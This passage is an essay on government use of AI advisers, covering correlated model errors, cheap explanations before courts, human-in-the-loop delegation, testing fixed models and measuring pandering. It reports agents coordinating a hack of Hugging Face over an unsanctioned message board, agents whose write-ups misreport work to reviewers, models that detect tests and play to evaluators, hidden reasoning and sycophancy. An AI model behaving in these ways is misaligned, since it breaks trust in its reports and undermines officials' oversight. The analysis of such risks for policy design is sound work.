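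AI models can also make the same mistake because they share a source, like panel members who have all read one misleading trial. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes an experiment during Japan's February 2026 election in which five models from three companies overwhelmingly directed left-leaning voters to the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers traced this to the information the models could access.

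Copies of one model also have the same aims, so they can't replace a committee whose members have opposite biases. An official can tell one copy to argue for farmers and another for taxpayers, which may bring out arguments on both sides, but both copies could still misjudge the harvest in the same way. The official also can't assume that the copies won't coordinate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even without communicating, two copies might both exaggerate, because each would respond to the same prompt in much the same way.

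Drawing on different sources of evidence is more promising than consulting more copies of the same AI. A ministry could give one system satellite images of crops and another the farms' accounts, or compare an AI's estimate with one from its own regional offices.

### When explanations become cheap

In Stephenson's theory of judicial review, a court learns from the effort an agency puts into defending a rule. If AI makes a thorough explanation almost effortless, OSHA can write one for a bad workplace rule as easily as for a good one. A court that can't tell the two rules apart may strike down both, and OSHA would then lose a good rule that it could once have defended with a thorough explanation.

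Stephenson expected courts to respond by demanding more elaborate explanations, but AI can make those easy to produce too. A judge who wants a signal of effort would have to look for work that still takes effort, such as new measurements in factories or a pilot program.

Gaps in an analysis are also harder to notice when text takes little effort to produce. The Supreme Court could fault NHTSA in the seatbelt case because the agency had said nothing about airbags. A language model would probably have added a few paragraphs on airbags, whether or not anyone at the agency had considered them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose write-ups convinced reviewers, often AI systems themselves, that the agents had done work they hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that kind of cheating.

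But explanations are useful for their content as well as the effort behind them. Insurers can use AI to test an invented argument about airbags. If AI makes arguments easier to check as fast as it makes them easier to write, a court with informed parties may lose little. The loss is greater where nobody has a reason to challenge the agency, or where a judge can't follow the dispute.

A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable record of how it reached a conclusion. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is a problem for a government trying to discover a model's aims, but it need not be one for a court, which tests whether the stated reasons fit the evidence.

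### Enforcing limits and taking decisions back

Software can enforce some limits better than a statute can. If Congress caps a subsidy at 0.9, a payment system can reject anything higher, so the cap holds even if the AI system that sets the subsidy faces no penalty. Limits that depend on facts, such as whether the year is bad, remain hard to enforce, especially if the same AI system also determines those facts.

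Investigating a suspected breach takes far more than a log of answers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, outside researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. *Returning to ARC* warns that even optimists about monitoring typically expect it to fail at some point, when humans relying on untrusted advice can't recognize malicious behavior even after someone points it out. A farm subsidy is much easier to check, but a complicated financial rescue might come closer to that point.

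Taking a decision back also requires officials who still know enough to make it. Suppose an official must choose between two policies that are equally likely to be right. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and research that settles the question takes effort equivalent to 0.3. Without AI, the official does the research and always chooses correctly, for a net payoff of 0.7. With advice that is right 75% of the time, research would add only 0.25, so the official skips it. The official's expected payoff rises to 0.75, but the official now makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

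*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyzes this effect when the effort research takes depends on how much uncertainty it removes. Under this assumption, AI advice never makes the final decision worse on average if there are only two possible states, but it can in some problems with more states. The paper recommends that evaluators track both what people decide and how much they still investigate for themselves.

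Requiring a human to make the final decision can also make decisions worse for another reason. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu 2024) models a principal who designs an algorithm and then either acts on its prediction or leaves the decision to a person with extra information and different aims. Xu's example is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child maltreatment. The highest scores lead to automatic action, and a social worker decides the other cases.

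Suppose the county's loss is 7 when it misses a case of harm and 3 when it investigates needlessly, so it wants to investigate if the chance of harm is above 30%. The social worker, who has to do the work, investigates only above 60%. The average chance is 40%, and the worker's own information changes it to either 20% or 70%. The worker then decides every case as the county would with the same information, and the county's expected loss is 1.2.

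Now suppose an algorithm first sorts the reports into two equal groups, with chances of 25% and 55%. In the lower group, even a worrying sign raises the chance only to 54%, so the worker investigates none of these cases. In the higher group, the county does better by ordering an investigation every time than by asking the worker. The county's expected loss rises to 1.55, even though the algorithm's information is accurate. Xu proves that delegation is strictly valuable only if the principal would make the same choices as the agent after seeing the agent's information. A rule that keeps a human in the loop should therefore depend on what that human knows and wants.

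### Testing a fixed model

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) treats advice from language models as cheap talk, because the models answer after seeing the relevant facts and can't commit to a policy that outsiders could verify. This fairly describes a commercial chatbot that its developer keeps changing, but a government can keep a fixed version of a model and test it on as many cases as it likes.

A fixed AI model could remove the main obstacle in Crawford and Sobel's theory, because it won't start exaggerating more once the floor discounts its reports. A model that overstates the necessary subsidy by 0.1 will usually keep overstating it by that amount, so the floor can subtract the error. The floor would have to keep its correction out of the model's instructions and measure the bias again after every update.

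Officials can measure an AI adviser's average bias by testing it on cases with known answers. If its errors on individual cases have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test on 100 independent cases estimates the average bias with a standard error of 0.02, so a bias of 0.1 would be easy to detect. Officials could run such a test in a day, while CBO has needed decades to build its forecasting record. The cases have to be new to the AI, since it may have learned the outcomes of old ones in training.

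The model may also behave differently if it recognizes the test. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that noticed the conflict between grader and user and chose what they thought the evaluators wanted. Developers can also spoil a test by training models on similar scenarios. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that such training suppressed the bad behavior in the test without reducing misalignment in separate audits. A ministry should therefore keep its test cases secret and make them look like ordinary work.

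Repeated questioning also works better on a model than on a committee chair, who remembers earlier answers and can keep them consistent. An official can put a question to a fresh copy of the model, reverse its wording and look for contradictions. Arguing with the model works less well. *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, from Tech Policy Press, describes research which found that models often give way to users who are wrong, especially if the users cite sources.

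Officials can also ask for work they can check. A recommendation to raise the subsidy by 0.1 reveals little about how the model arrived at it, but a spreadsheet that calculates the subsidy from harvest and price data lets an analyst change each assumption and see which ones matter. The analyst still has to judge whether the spreadsheet leaves out something important.

### Measuring how far advice follows the facts

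In these models, committees usually favor a particular policy, but an AI adviser may favor whatever the user would like to hear. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI system that knows more than its user and values both accuracy and the user's perceived welfare, so it tilts its advice toward what the user would like to believe.

A simple example has similar features. Suppose an official's new belief is the average of what they expected and what the system advises. The system gives equal weight to the squared error in its advice and the squared distance between the official's new belief and the one they would prefer. Its best advice is then

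0.8*t* + 0.4*p* − 0.2*q*,

where *t* is the subsidy the facts call for, *p* is the answer the official would like and *q* is the answer the official expected.

Suppose the right answer is 0.5, but money is short and the official would like it to be 0.2. If the official also expects 0.2, the system advises 0.44, which moves the official's belief from 0.2 to 0.32, closer to the truth. If the official correctly expects 0.5, the system advises 0.38, which moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.44, further from the truth. The advice is less accurate in the second case because the system is offsetting an expectation the official dislikes. Egorov and Sonin likewise find that pandering does the most damage when people's preferences and beliefs diverge, contrary to the usual worry about echo chambers. In *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026), Egorov says that such people are probably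 the most likely to consult AI.

People who understand the incentive can filter out the predictable part of the slant. Egorov and Sonin find that such people still learn less than they could, because the system makes its advice less responsive to the facts. People who underestimate the incentive mistake pandering for information. Better-informed people get more informative and less slanted advice, so a ministry has another reason to keep its own experts.

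Egorov and Sonin also show how to measure how much the advice responds to the facts when nobody can change or observe the facts. A tester asks the same question repeatedly, varying the preferences and beliefs that the user states. In the example, raising the stated preference by 0.1 raises the advice by 0.04, and raising the stated expectation by 0.1 lowers it by 0.02, so their weights are 0.4 and −0.2. The weights on the facts, the preference and the expectation add up to 1, because raising all three by 0.1 would raise the advice by 0.1. The weight on the facts must therefore be 1 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8.

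This calculation works only if the model of the adviser is roughly right, and it can't detect a constant slant. If training had added 0.1 to every answer, changing the user's stated views would leave that 0.1 in place. A test on cases with known answers would reveal the slant, so a government needs both methods.

During the 2026 US midterm elections, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) varied what the system knew about its users more crudely. It had 160 people ask election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, with the system's memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.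 Because memory can reveal a user's preferences and beliefs together, the study can't separate the two or measure how closely the answers followed the facts.

Advice that panders can still be useful. In a model from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), sycophancy doesn't distort choices if users know how strong it is, but users who underestimate it mistake some of it for evidence. In the paper's experiment, which had 1,500 participants and covered 30 kinds of decision, the AI system disproportionately offered points in favor of what people were already inclined to do. On average, its advice still moved them away from their initial leanings.
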